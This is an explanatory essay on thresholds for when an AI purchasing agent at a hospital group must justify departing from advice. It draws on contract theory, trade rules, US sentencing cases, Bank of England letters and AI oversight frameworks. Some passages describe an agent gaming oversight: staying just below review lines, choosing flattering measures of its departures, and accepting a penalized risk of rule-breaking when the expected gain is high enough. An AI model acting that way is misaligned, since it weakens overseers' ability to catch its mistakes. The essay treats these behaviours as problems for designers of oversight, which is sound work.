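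They tried a range of cut-offs on past decisions, and the one with the lowest total cost was consistently near 50%. But their formula adds a cost for every missed error and also subtracts a credit for every caught one, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice and favours more review than the costs justify. The hospital group could test cut-offs on its own past departures in the same way, as long as it counts each avoided loss only once.

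### Free choice up to a threshold, with an escape clause

An agent that knows where the cut-off is can adapt to it, but the cost rule assumes that the agent's mistakes don't depend on the cut-off. Halac and Yared (2016) analyse this kind of response in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*. In their model, a principal (such as a company's headquarters) leaves spending decisions to an agent (such as a division manager). The agent knows more than the principal about how much the division needs, but always wants to spend more than the principal would. The principal can limit the agent's spending and pay to verify the need, but can't reward the agent with money.

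If verification is impossible, a cap is the best rule under conditions that common examples satisfy. In one of these examples, scaled to the hospital group, the need is equally likely to be any amount from €50,000 to €150,000, and the agent wants to spend €12,000 more than the need. The best cap is €138,000. When the need is €126,000 or less, the agent overspends by €12,000. When the need is greater, the agent spends €138,000, which is sometimes too much and sometimes too little but right on average.

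If verification is cheap enough, the best rule is what Halac and Yared call a threshold with an escape clause. The agent can spend any amount up to a cap without question. If it needs considerably more, it can ask for verification and receive the amount the principal considers right. The cap can be lower than it would be without verification because it doesn't have to accommodate the greatest needs.

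Verifying every decision is never optimal, however little verification costs. Suppose the principal verifies everything, then lets the agent skip verification if it spends the smallest amount that could ever be right. An agent that always wants to spend more accepts this only to avoid its own share of the verification cost. Halac and Yared assume that this share is no larger than the principal's cost, so whenever the agent prefers to skip verification, the principal gains even more by skipping it. If the hospital group worries only about overspending, it therefore has no reason to read a justification for an order so small that no smaller one could have been right.

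Neither extreme works well in the related model in *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) either, where an expert proposes one of several options to a principal and may favour the wrong one. Delegating everything can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of what the best policy would, and so can relying on inspection alone, so the principal has to combine the two.

When verification is more expensive, Halac and Yared find that it can be better to verify only middling amounts and let the agent spend small and very large amounts freely. An agent with a modest need would like to claim a middling one, but verification would reveal the false claim. It could spend a very large amount without verification, but that is more than it wants. The principal thus limits spending by agents with modest needs and saves the cost of verifying the greatest needs. In return, it has to give agents in the middle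 more than they need, or they would choose one of the large unverified amounts instead. Some agents with greater needs also overspend.

Exempting the largest purchases works only if the agent's bias is moderate. An agent that always wants more would always take the largest unverified amount. Halac and Yared show that, for such an agent, the threshold with an escape clause is best whenever verification is worthwhile. The hospital group doesn't know how much its agent would spend if left alone, so it shouldn't exempt the largest purchases to save reading time.

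The principal must also keep two promises that it will later want to break. It must let an agent in the middle overspend even after verification has revealed the true need, and it must punish an agent that asks for verification when its need is too small, although by then both would prefer the right amount. Halac and Yared therefore consider a principal that can revise the limits after learning whether the agent asked for verification and what the verification showed. This principal always grants a verified agent the right amount. It also lowers the large unverified amounts, since it knows that they are excessive and that the agents who chose them would be content with less. Verifying only the middle then no longer works, and the threshold with an escape clause is best whenever verification is worth its cost.

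Hospital managers who have just learned that an order is €10,000 too large will not want to leave the order unchanged just to keep an earlier promise. The simple rule suits them better because it does not require them to do so.

### Caps and escapes in world trade

Governments have used a rule of this kind for decades. Members of the World Trade Organization agree on a maximum tariff for each product and may set any tariff up to it. To exceed the maximum temporarily, a government must show in an investigation that imports are seriously harming a domestic industry, or are likely to. In *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, Beshkar and Bond (2017) examined 416,156 country-product combinations. In 2007, the actual tariff was below the maximum in 54% of them. Between 1995 and 2010, governments opened safeguard investigations, the main route to exceeding the maximum, in only 0.39% of them, and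 imposed safeguards in fewer than half of those.

In their model, the maximum tariff should be lower where verification is cheaper and where a country's interests diverge more from everyone else's. Greater divergence should also lead to more escapes. The trade data fit the predictions about divergence, since maximum tariffs are lower and safeguards more frequent where a country can gain more at its trading partners' expense. This is a correlation, but it agrees with the cost rule, under which the cut-off should be lower when reading takes less effort or the agent is less trustworthy.

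Escapes may be rare partly because the investigation is slow and expensive for the government seeking an escape. An AI agent can write a justification with almost no effort, so it would use an escape clause far more readily unless the hospital group discouraged unfounded claims in some other way.

### How far the model fits an AI agent

An agent using the escape clause asks for approval before placing an order, whereas one that only has to justify its departures places the order first. The threat of verification then restrains the second agent only if a bad justification has consequences, such as a cancelled order or a smaller budget.

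The model also assumes the principal knows that the agent wants to spend too much, but the hospital group may not know whether its agent tends to overspend or underspend. An agent trained to cut costs could order too few gloves, and a threshold for excess spending would not catch this. The group could set a separate threshold for underspending, but then a very small order could also be a mistake, and the argument for leaving the smallest amounts unread would no longer hold.

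In the model, verification always reveals the true need, but the hospital group's readers miss half of all mistakes. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) examines verification that sometimes fails to detect a lie. The principal can be sure that an agent caught lying did lie, but when no lie is found, either the agent was truthful or the verification failed. This makes it harder to keep agents honest. The best rule may also treat the most extreme claims alike, since agents are most tempted to exaggerate these.

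Halac and Yared conjecture that their results still hold if verification is accurate enough, but they give no figure. In some models where agents support their claims with evidence, the principal gains nothing from being able to bind itself in advance, but Silva (2020), in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence*, shows that this result depends on perfectly accurate evidence. Because its readers miss half the mistakes, the hospital group should take the general form of the rule from the theory and the numbers from its own records.

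### One line or several

With a single cut-off of €2,500, a departure with €2,400 at stake needs only a log entry, while one with €2,600 at stake needs a full justification. The group could add a middle tier in which the agent gives a one-line reason. Suppose reading that reason takes 90 seconds, costs €2.50, and lets the reader notice one mistake in ten. Reading it is worthwhile when more than 2.50 / (0.02 × 0.1) = €1,250 is at stake. A full justification costs another €22.50 and raises the chance of noticing a mistake by 40 percentage points, so it is worth the extra money when more than 22.50 / (0.02 × 0.4), or about €2,810, is at stake.

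| Avoidable loss | What the agent provides | Cost of reading | Chance that a reader notices a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €1,250 | Log entry | none | 0% without random checks |
| €1,250 to €2,810 | Log entry and one-line reason | €2.50 | 10% |
| Over €2,810 | Log entry and full justification | €25 | 50% |

On these figures the middle tier saves very little. Compared with a single cut-off, it saves at most €2.50 per departure, when €2,500 is at stake. If the group still values its readers' time at four times what it pays them, both cut-offs rise fourfold, to €5,000 and €11,250.

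The middle tier is much more useful if software can check the reasons. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes agents that support a proposed action with claims of fixed types. A program compares these claims with known limits and with one another. It may check only a few claims, chosen at random, but this can still keep agents honest if the system gives less weight to proposals that nobody can verify. The purchasing agent could choose "recommended supplier out of stock" from a list and add a date, which the ordering system could then check against its records. If a check costs five cents and still catches one mistake in ten, the cut-off for one-line reasons falls to €25. The list should have no catch-all entry, because online platforms readily use theirs.

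Any line gives the agent a reason to stay just below it. In Halac and Yared's model, agents that want to spend slightly more than the cap spend exactly the cap, because their need is too small to justify using the escape clause. A purchasing agent may stay below the line if its developers mark it down for mistakes that readers notice. With a single line, the chance that a reader notices a mistake jumps from almost zero to 50% at that line. With the middle tier, it rises to 10% at the lower line and from 10% to 50% at the upper one, so most of the incentive to stay below the upper line remains.

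The hospital group can look for this by counting the departures just below and just above each line. Trimming a €2,900 order to €2,800 does little harm. It is worse if the agent has given up a good departure and ordered from the recommended supplier whose factory burned down. The count won't show this because an agent that follows advice has no departure to log. The group could also look for such cases by moving the line when it replays past decisions.

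## Thresholds by stakes and by reversibility

The €2,500 cut-off applies to the loss the hospital group can still avoid after a reader notices a mistake. That loss depends on how much worse the departure could turn out than the advice, and on how much of the damage the group can still undo when someone reads the justification.

### The gap between departing and complying

Suppose the purchasing office recommends a €5 million order of infusion pumps, and the agent places it exactly as advised. The agent doesn't have to justify the order, even though it may be the group's largest of the year. If the pumps turn out to be unsuitable, the purchasing office has to explain why it recommended them.

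The stakes of a departure are the difference between what the group could lose by departing from the advice and what it could lose by following it. They may depend very little on the size of the order, as four invented cases show.

| Departure | Value of the order | Possible loss from departing | Possible loss from complying | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another haulier for the pumps | €5,000,000 | €400 | €0 | €400 |
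| Delivery of the pumps three weeks later | €5,000,000 | €180,000 | €6,000 | €174,000 |
| A cheaper relay for a scanner | €90 | €20,000 | €50 | €19,950 |
| No new order of saline | €0 | €48,000 | €900 | €47,100 |

The new haulier offers the same insurance and delivery date, so the group loses at most a €400 discount. Later delivery saves €6,000 in storage, but extending the lease on the group's current pumps could cost €180,000. The cheaper relay saves €50, but if it fails, a scanner could stand idle for two days. A threshold based on order value would require the agent to justify the change of haulier but not the choice of relay.

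In the last case, the purchasing office recommended buying more saline and the agent decided that the stock would last. If the agent is wrong, the group has to cancel twelve operations at €4,000 each. If it had followed the advice, at worst €900 worth of saline would have expired. Doing nothing is easy to overlook because it leaves no order, invoice or delivery behind. The ordering system can detect a missing order only if every recommendation to act has a deadline. Without a deadline, the agent could postpone the saline order every week without producing a log entry.

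### Whose estimate counts

An agent has to estimate the stakes of a departure from advice as what the group would lose if the departure proved to be a mistake. It can't use the expected loss, because an agent that tries to save money departs only when it expects the departure to cost less. The expected loss would always be negative, so a threshold based on it would never require a justification. Even if the agent thinks that extending the lease on the old pumps is very unlikely to be necessary, it still has to enter €180,000 as the possible loss.

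This works only if the agent knows about the lease. If the purchasing office chose the delivery date because of the lease but didn't say so, only the office can estimate the loss from ignoring the date. It could attach to each recommendation the amount the group stands to lose if the agent does something else. However, it can't estimate the loss from alternatives it never considered, and its figures may be as old as its recommendations. It also has a reason to exaggerate, since a high figure forces the agent to explain itself, just as the agent may have a reason to understate the loss.

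Using the higher of the two estimates catches more departures above the cut-off, but it also selects more that are below it. If a departure's true stakes are €2,000, which is below the cut-off, and each side is equally likely to estimate €1,000 or €3,000, a single estimate exceeds the cut-off half the time, while the higher of two independent estimates exceeds it three-quarters of the time. If the true stakes are €3,000, which is above the cut-off, and the estimates are equally likely to be €2,000 or €4,000, using the higher one reduces the chance of missing the departure from 50% to 25%. If far more departures lie just below the cut-off than just above it, the group will gain more needless justifications than useful ones.

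The hospital group could use the average of the two estimates for most departures and the higher estimate only when they differ by, say, a factor of five. A gap that large suggests that one side knows about something the other doesn't, such as the lease.

### Average loss and worst plausible loss

A mistake with one relay always costs the group €1,500, while a mistake with another costs nothing 99 times out of 100 and €150,000 the other time. Both mistakes cost €1,500 on average, so a cut-off based on average cost exempts both.

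This is usually reasonable for losses of money, because a large hospital group makes so many purchases that rare losses roughly even out over a few years. It is much less reasonable if the rare loss closes an intensive care unit. The group's records are also a poor guide to rare losses. If the agent makes 12 mistakes a month with a certain type of part, and one such mistake in 10,000 leads to a disaster, a disaster would happen about once in 70 years, and the records would almost certainly contain none.

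The group could add a second threshold for the worst plausible loss, but it has to define "plausible". Almost any purchase could conceivably kill someone; even a torn glove can spread an infection. The group could define the worst plausible loss as the smallest amount that at most one mistake in 200 would exceed. For the second relay, this is €150,000. If the second threshold is €100,000, the agent has to justify buying that relay, even though a reading costs €25 and saves only €15 on average. The extra €10 is comparable to an insurance premium.

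A penalty in training has the same weakness as an average. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for controls that operate while an AI agent runs, considers an agent that gains *G* if a risky act goes well and receives a penalty *M* if the act breaks a rule. The agent prefers the risky act to a safe one that gains nothing whenever the probability of breaking the rule is below

*G* / (*G* + *M*).

If the gain is €1,000 and the penalty is €1 million, the agent accepts any risk of the penalty below about one in 1,000. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. Besanson concludes that rules an agent must never break should be enforced by software that blocks the action, not through the agent's rewards. A duty to justify also discourages departures without ruling them out, so it is not enough where a single loss would be intolerable.

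### Harms that nobody invoices

The cost rule counts only losses that appear in the hospital group's accounts. It leaves out the extra pain a patient suffers from a cheaper needle, and the harm to a neighbouring hospital that runs out of saline because the agent bought up the region's supply.

The group could put a price on such harms and add them to the financial losses. But the people who choose the price don't suffer the pain, and if the price is too low, the total will look exact but understate the harm. The group could instead list departures that always need a justification, whatever they cost, such as any change to a product that enters a patient's bloodstream.

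A list like this can quickly use up reading capacity. If 3,000 departures a month are on it, they take half of the 6,000 readings before the monetary threshold selects any. The group could require a justification only the first time the agent makes a particular substitution, and a new one when the product or the patients change. Pharmacists and nurses can help draw up the part of the list that protects patients. Nobody in the group represents the neighbouring hospital, so its losses will be missing from the list unless someone asks the hospital about them.

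### What it takes to undo a decision

Reversibility depends on how much of the loss the group can recover, what recovery costs, and how long the group has to do it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into four classes: exact restoration, compensation, difficult recovery and irreversible effects. A hospital order can pass through all four. Before the supplier packs the goods, the group can cancel. After delivery, it can return them for a fee. Once the goods have been shared out among twelve wards, someone has to collect them first, and the group can't return a sterile pack that a surgeon has opened.

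According to the paper, an undo command is therefore not enough to let an agent act alone. Someone also needs a record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it, a tested way of doing so, and protection for any work done since. The action must also have had no irreversible effects outside the system. The paper's experiments confirmed several of its assumptions about recovery, but they also revealed an exception in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, and showed that recovery in web browsers depended on the browser.

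*Can You Undo It?* concerns software, but its condition about authority matters for any agent. If an agent is so powerful that nobody can overrule it, other people cannot reverse its departures from advice without its agreement, even when reversing them would be technically easy.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences, not only by the command. Restoring a file on one computer doesn't retract a version the company has already released. In the hospital example, the agent can cancel its order with a new supplier, but that won't bring back stock the recommended supplier has since sold to someone else.

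Resetting the agent can create a similar illusion. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's working memory, which its operators can always roll back, from the changes it has made to the world, which they may be able to reverse only in part. A reset erases the agent's memory of the 400 boxes of tubing it ordered, but it doesn't cancel the order.

### When the readers are slower than the undo window

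A supplier of made-to-measure implants lets the group cancel an order within two hours of placing it. If readers take two days to reach a justification, they can no longer cancel the order, so it is effectively irreversible. To know whether an order is reversible, the group therefore needs to know how long justifications wait to be read as well as the supplier's terms.

Working hours make the problem worse. Each reader works 150 of the roughly 730 hours in a month, so if all ten work the same shifts, nobody is reading about four-fifths of the time. An implant order placed at 7 p.m. on a Friday becomes final at 9 p.m., but the first reader arrives at 8 a.m. on Monday. The group could put justifications for orders that soon become final at the front of the queue and have the agent hold those orders until a reader is on duty.

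Some tools already set different rules for different kinds of action. According to its documentation, R-fx Networks' security tool lets an AI agent take some defensive actions immediately, such as blocking an address at the firewall. The tool then notifies an operator, who has 15 minutes to veto the action. Destructive actions, such as cleaning files, always need explicit approval. The veto offers very little protection if the operator is asleep, though 15 minutes may be enough for a company with someone on duty all night.

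In Besanson's design, every rule that sends a decision to a person must state how long the action remains reversible, and the system blocks the action if that person cannot answer in time. Blocking is sensible for a bank transfer but could be disastrous for the saline order, because it has the same effect as deciding not to buy any saline.

An agent with an adviser can also default to following the advice. But most of the purchasing agent's departures are sound, so following the advice whenever the readers are busy would lose many savings. The group should use this default only for departures that are expensive to get wrong and impossible to undo.

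### When a justification is due

Reversibility fits into the cost rule through *L*, the loss that the group avoids when a reader notices a mistake. Let *S* be the stakes, *r* the share of *S* that the group can still recover after the reading, and *k* the cost of undoing the decision. If undoing it is worthwhile at all, *L* equals *r* × *S* − *k*. A reading can also teach the group something that prevents later mistakes. If this is worth *V* on average, reading a justification after the decision pays when

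*p* × *q* × (*r* × *S* − *k*) + *V* > *c*.

Leaving out *k* and *V*, the cut-off for the stakes is €2,500 divided by *r*. If the group can recover half the loss, the cut-off rises to €5,000, and if it can recover a tenth, to €25,000. If it can recover nothing, reading the justification is never worthwhile. Irreversible decisions still deserve more attention than reversible ones, but they should get it before the agent acts.

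A justification can be due before the decision takes effect without turning into a request for approval. The agent sends its reason, waits for a fixed time and then acts, even if nobody has replied. A reader who notices a mistake can send new advice, which the agent must consider, or the group can use its own power to stop the order. The price of this is delay, and the group pays it for good departures as well as bad ones. If the delay costs *D* on average, reading beforehand is better than reading afterwards when

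*p* × *q* × (1 − *r*) × *S* > *D*.

The table shows three departures with stakes of €10,000. It uses the same 2% chance of a serious mistake, 50% chance that the reader notices it, and cost of €25 per reading. The delay costs €30. The figures exclude the cost of undoing and the value of learning, and assume that a mistake noticed beforehand is always prevented.

| Departure | Share recoverable afterwards | Net gain from reading afterwards | Net gain from reading beforehand |
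|---|---|---|---|
| Saline that the supplier takes back for a month | 100% | €75 | €45 |
| Tubing that the supplier takes back at half price | 50% | €25 | €45 |
| Implants that the group can cancel for two hours | 0% | −€25 | €45 |

On these figures, the group should ask for the justification beforehand whenever it could recover less than 70% of the loss later. If the delay costs more than €75, for example because a discount is about to expire, reading the justification beforehand costs more than it saves for all of the three.

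The group may still want to read about the implants after it is too late to cancel them. Suppose noticing a mistake lets the developers correct a fault in the agent that would have cost another €5,000 over the coming months. Then *V* is 0.02 × 0.5 × 5,000 = €50, and the loss of €25 becomes a gain of €25. But once the developers have corrected the fault, they will learn almost nothing from a second justification with the same mistake.

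### Keeping options open

A decision can also do harm by ruling out a better one later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the value of preserving it is uncertain. If development is irreversible and waiting brings new information, waiting has a value of its own, which they called quasi-option value. This is true even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

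The same reasoning applies to a long contract. Suppose the purchasing office recommends buying the dye for its scanners month by month, and the agent wants to sign for five years. If the hospitals keep using the dye (a 70% chance), the contract saves €100,000. If a new product replaces it (a 30% chance), the contract costs €150,000. Signing now gains 0.7 × 100,000 − 0.3 × 150,000 = €25,000 on average, so departing from the advice looks worthwhile.

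In six months, however, the group will know whether the new product works. If it waits and signs only when the dye is still needed, it saves slightly less (€85,000) but avoids the bad outcome. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 85,000 = €59,500 on average. Signing now gains €25,000 compared with buying monthly for ever, but loses €34,500 compared with following the advice, which leaves the group free to sign later. Anyone who ignored the option to sign later when estimating the stakes would approve the contract.

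Waiting has this value only if the group learns something and can still act on it. If a saline supplier reserves its last stock for the group until Friday, an agent that waits past Friday for a better forecast loses the stock. Accepting the reservation keeps the group's options open, because the group can cancel it for €500. Doing nothing is therefore not always the cautious choice, and reversibility, like the stakes, has to be judged by comparing the departure with the advice.

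When both choices are hard to undo, a small step may provide the missing information. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, on the blog fintechpov, recommends "progressive commitment", where an agent takes a smaller or more reversible step and checks the result before committing further. The purchasing agent could try new tubing on one ward before ordering it for every hospital. But if a rule is applied to each step separately, the agent might never have to give a justification.

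### Amounts and reversibility in rules for AI agents

In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for AI agents in finance. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists eight companies that helped develop it, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa. The framework places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution.

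Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the checkpoint. A structured record contains what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Software verifies the agent's identity and compares the proposed action with the institution's own rulebook. It then denies the action, sends it to a person, or lets it proceed, with or without flagging it for monitoring. A tamper-evident log records each outcome.

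The last of those outcomes comes closest to a justification, because the agent acts on its own decision and a person may look at the reason later. SAFR applies whether or not anyone has advised against the action, so a bank that adopted it for departures from advice would have to add the advice to the record. But the framework is a practical way to handle a large number of reasons, since software reads them all first and people see only some of them.

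Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and Fintech News Singapore describes it as a reference model that institutions can adapt to their own systems. Its checks include risk thresholds, and its rulebook is configurable, so a bank could require a person to review a large payment only if the payment can't be recalled.

Singapore's IMDA, the government body for information technology and media, explicitly lists reversibility among the factors that determine the risk of an agent's actions, along with their scope and the agent's autonomy. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in Singapore's The Business Times by an officer of the database company MongoDB, proposes setting thresholds by customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. It cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made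 up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. At that cost, a badly placed threshold soon becomes expensive. The article gives no formula for placing thresholds, but it calls for evidence on which interventions catch material problems.

Researchers have also proposed the criteria for thresholds without setting values. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions, allows others and sends the rest to a person, based on reversibility and on the damage if the action is wrong. It leaves designers to choose how finely to grade each criterion. Too few grades make the gate block safe actions, while too many make the classification hard to maintain. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, includes thresholds for human review by risk level and amount, but leaves their calibration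 to future work and reports no measured values.

A better classification can create more work for people. In a replay of recorded agent activity, *Can You Undo It?* found that accounting for an action's exposure improved coverage but slightly increased the number of harmless actions that needed approval. The paper also states that its results don't show that all its labels are correct or that using them reduces harm in practice.

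The hospital group can fill in some of the missing numbers because it knows how often suppliers accepted returns, how much they refunded and how long its readers took. It can then calculate *r* for each type of purchase and apply the cost rule, instead of choosing a round number for "high value" and labelling some purchases "irreversible".

### How many actions are irreversible

Reading justifications beforehand is practical only if irreversible departures are fairly rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough measurement from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public programming interface. A tool call is a single operation by an agent, such as editing a file or sending a message. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

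Claude classified each tool call using its context, including the conversation up to that point, but Anthropic could not link separate calls into longer tasks or tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Its researchers checked the method against internal data where they could, but privacy rules prevented them from inspecting customer data by hand. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times and can usually restore the old version.

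The 0.8% figure is a share of tool calls, and the purchasing agent may need 50 calls to check the stock, compare suppliers and place one order. Perhaps only the last of these has an effect that the group can't undo. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible, there would be an average of 0.4 irreversible calls per purchase. With no more than one in each purchase, 40% of the agent's 60,000 monthly departures would be irreversible, or 24,000 a month, which is four times the group's reading capacity. If 0.8% of departures were irreversible instead, there would be 480 a month, and one reader could examine all of them beforehand in 120 hours.

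Many of those 24,000 would be trivial, since even a box of pens is irreversible if the supplier won't take it back. With a delay cost of €30, reading about an irreversible departure beforehand gains the group €45 when the stakes are €10,000, but nothing when they are €5,500. The group should therefore count its irreversible departures above €5,500, purchase by purchase, before deciding how many readers it needs on duty.

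## Thresholds by how far the agent departs from the advice

A threshold based on stakes or reversibility relies on an estimate of loss, which may be wrong. A threshold based on how far the decision is from the advice often needs no such estimate. If the purchasing office recommends 400 boxes of gloves and the agent orders 520, the hospital group can calculate the gap from its own records. It still has to choose a measure, and American courts have disagreed for years about how to measure the gap between a prison sentence and the recommended one.

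### Advisory sentences in American federal courts

Before sentencing someone, a U.S. federal judge must calculate a recommended range, in months of prison, from guidelines written by the U.S. Sentencing Commission. The range depends on the crime and the offender's criminal record. Judges had to stay within it in most cases until 2005, when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. They must still consider the range but may choose a different sentence.

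According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Completing the SOR Form* (2025), judges must give reasons in writing for any sentence outside the recommended range, even one that misses it by a month. Inside the range, they must explain why they chose a particular point only if the range is more than 24 months wide. A judge can therefore choose any sentence in a range of 30 to 37 months without explaining the choice, but must explain even a sentence in the middle of a range of 151 to 188 months. If the second rule didn't exist, judges given vague advice could impose very different sentences without explaining them.

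In the 2025 fiscal year, judges stayed within the range in 51.5% of cases, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. The other sentences, about 32,000 of them, each required written reasons. But judges may face few consequences for omitting them. Clausen, in an article on this requirement, finds that most federal appeals courts uphold a sentence without written reasons if the judge's remarks in court show that it was reasonable.

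### Why the Supreme Court rejected a formula

The leading case on the size of a departure is the US Supreme Court's *Gall v. United States* (2007). As a student in Iowa, Brian Gall joined a group selling ecstasy and made over $30,000. He left after seven months, gave up drugs, finished his degree and later started a business. Prosecutors charged him three and a half years after he left. The recommended range was 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to 36 months' probation and explained why at length.

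An appeals court called this a "100% downward variance" and overturned it. The court held that the strength of a justification must be proportional to the distance from the range, and that a sentence this far outside it required extraordinary circumstances. The Supreme Court reversed by 7 to 2.

The Court found problems with how the appeals court measured both departures and the reasons for them. Percentages exaggerate departures from short sentences, and probation is always 100% below the range, whether the advice is one month or 100 years. Counting probation as zero also ignores its restrictions. Gall, for example, had to take random drug tests and could not move or change jobs without telling his probation officer. Nobody knows what percentage reduction each reason justifies, and the Court asked whether leaving a conspiracy justifies more or less than 30%. It also objected that requiring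 extraordinary circumstances comes close to presuming that any sentence outside the range is unreasonable, which would make the guidelines almost binding again.

The Court still told judges to consider the extent of a departure, and found it uncontroversial that a major one needs a stronger justification than a minor one. Justice Alito, dissenting, argued that judges should have to give the guidelines significant weight. He expected sentences for similar crimes to vary more if judges merely had to acknowledge the guidelines.

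A formula can reasonably be used to decide when an AI agent must justify a departure, because a mistake wastes only some reading time. Whether the justification is good enough should remain a matter of judgement. If the hospital group demanded extraordinary reasons for every large departure, its agent might follow badly outdated advice just because the right decision was far from it.

### A departure that failed

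FindLaw's *United States of America v. Skylar D. Henshaw* reproduces a 2018 ruling on an even larger departure. Police arrested Henshaw while he was helping a friend buy a kilogram of cocaine. Two earlier drug convictions raised his recommended sentence to 151–188 months, and his own lawyer asked for 57 months. The judge gave him five years' probation. Prosecutors appealed, and the appeals court overturned the sentence.

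The judge's explanation covered Henshaw's difficult family history, the harshness of the rules for repeat offenders, and the job and family support he might lose by going to prison. But the judge gave him probation after remarking that he had a poor record on it. Earlier courts had revoked his probation twice, and he was serving two other non-prison sentences when he committed the new crimes. The appeals court could not see how probation would deter him. One of its judges added that probation might have been reasonable if the sentencing judge had explained more thoroughly how it would deter him.

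Both judges went 100% below the range, so the two departures are identical in percentage terms, but Henshaw's is five times as large in months (151 against 30). The appeals court gave weight to both the size of the departure and the failure to answer the strongest argument for following the advice. The same test can apply to the purchasing agent. If the purchasing office advises against a supplier because it has delivered late twice, a justification that praises the supplier's prices and ignores its late deliveries is inadequate, however long it is.

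Courts have two advantages that the hospital group lacks. Prison sentences share a single scale, while a purchase can differ from the advice in product, supplier, quantity, price and date at once. Court cases also have two opposing sides, so the loser can challenge a bad explanation in a higher court, while an order of gloves has no opposing party to appeal it. However, the Supreme Court told appeals courts to defer to sentencing judges partly because those judges see the witnesses and evidence themselves. The group's readers can examine the same stock records as the agent, so they have less reason to defer to it.

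### Departures become variances

American lawyers used to divide sentences outside the guideline range into two kinds. A "departure" relied on a ground provided in the guidelines, such as coercion, while a "variance" relied on the broader factors in the sentencing statute. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) deleted most of the departure provisions and reduced the procedure from three steps to two, so judges now calculate the range and then consider the factors in the statute. A sentence outside the range is now usually called a variance, though the guidelines still have separate provisions for offenders who help the authorities.

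The Commission intended the change to have a neutral effect on sentences. Judges can still rely on the facts that used to support a departure, and they must still explain a sentence outside the range. Variances already made up 31.2% of sentences in 2025, while downward departures that the government had not requested made up 1.4%.

The Commission attributes part of this shift to a 2008 Supreme Court decision. Judges had to give the parties advance notice of an unexpected departure, but the Court held that they did not have to for a variance. An AI agent's rules should avoid such a difference, because it would give the agent a reason to use whichever category carries fewer duties.

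### Months or percentages

The Supreme Court did not specify how to measure how far a sentence departs from the range. Deuschle, in *Fun with Numbers*, found in 2013 that five federal appeals courts used percentages and five others rejected them. In one of his examples, a man who had sold false identity documents was sentenced to 60 months when the range was 37 to 46, which put him 14 months, or 30%, above the top of the range. Deuschle suspects that 30% sounds like more than 14 months, and cites research by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on how the wording of a choice changes people's preferences.

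Courts can also get different percentages from the same sentence. One appeals court described a sentence as two-thirds below the range, and then as more than three-quarters below once it had subtracted a mandatory minimum. An agent that could choose the base of the percentage could make its departures look smaller, so the rule should fix the base in advance.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Extent of Downward Variances by Type of Crime* shows how much the choice of measure matters. The table below gives the average reductions in 2025 for four types of crime.

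| Type of crime | Reduction in months | Reduction in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 80 | 34.6% |
| Drug trafficking | 42 | 38.0% |
| Fraud, theft and embezzlement | 17 | 56.6% |
| Tax | 12 | 61.1% |

Judges departed furthest from the advice in murder cases and least in tax cases when departures are measured in months, but the order is exactly reversed when they are measured in percentages. A threshold of 24 months would select many murder sentences and few tax sentences, and a threshold of 50% would probably do the opposite.

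Deuschle favors measuring the departure in months. Some courts instead count the steps between the sentence and the advice on the guidelines' own scale of seriousness. This method uses the adviser's view of which differences are comparable, but it only works if the adviser has such a scale.

### The Bank of England's one-point rule

The Governor of the Bank of England has a much simpler duty to explain. The British government sets an inflation target, which the Bank tries to meet mainly by changing interest rates. When inflation is more than one percentage point from the target, the Governor must send an open letter to the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, kept the target at 2%, according to ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target* (2026), so inflation above 3% or below 1% still requires a letter. The Bank has said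 that when inflation is close to the target and shocks are small, its instructions can be read as leaving it almost complete discretion.

HM Treasury's *Open Letters Between The Governor Of The Bank Of England* (2025) lists what the Governor must explain, including why inflation has moved, what the Bank is doing about it and how long inflation should take to return to target. The Governor publishes the letter with the minutes of the next interest-rate meeting, so the committee has time to agree on a response. If inflation is still more than a point off target three months later, the Governor must write again. A similar interval would suit an AI agent that keeps departing from the same advice, because its readers would get an update every three months instead of a new justification for every order.

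Governor Andrew Bailey wrote a letter on 30 April 2026, after inflation had risen from 3.0% in February to 3.3% in March. Bailey (2026) attributed 0.3 percentage points of inflation directly to energy prices, which had risen because of the conflict in the Middle East. Without that contribution, inflation would have been about 3.0%, and no letter would have been due. Metals Mine's *UK BOE Inflation Letter*, a calendar for traders, dates the latest letter to 17 September 2026.

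A fixed threshold is simple, but small errors matter when the figure is close to it. HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2025) notes that an error about vehicle tax had raised the published inflation rate for April 2025 by 0.1 points, to 3.5%. The Governor would have had to write a letter even at the correct rate of 3.4%. Had the true rate been 3.0%, the same error would have raised the published rate to 3.1% and required an unnecessary letter.

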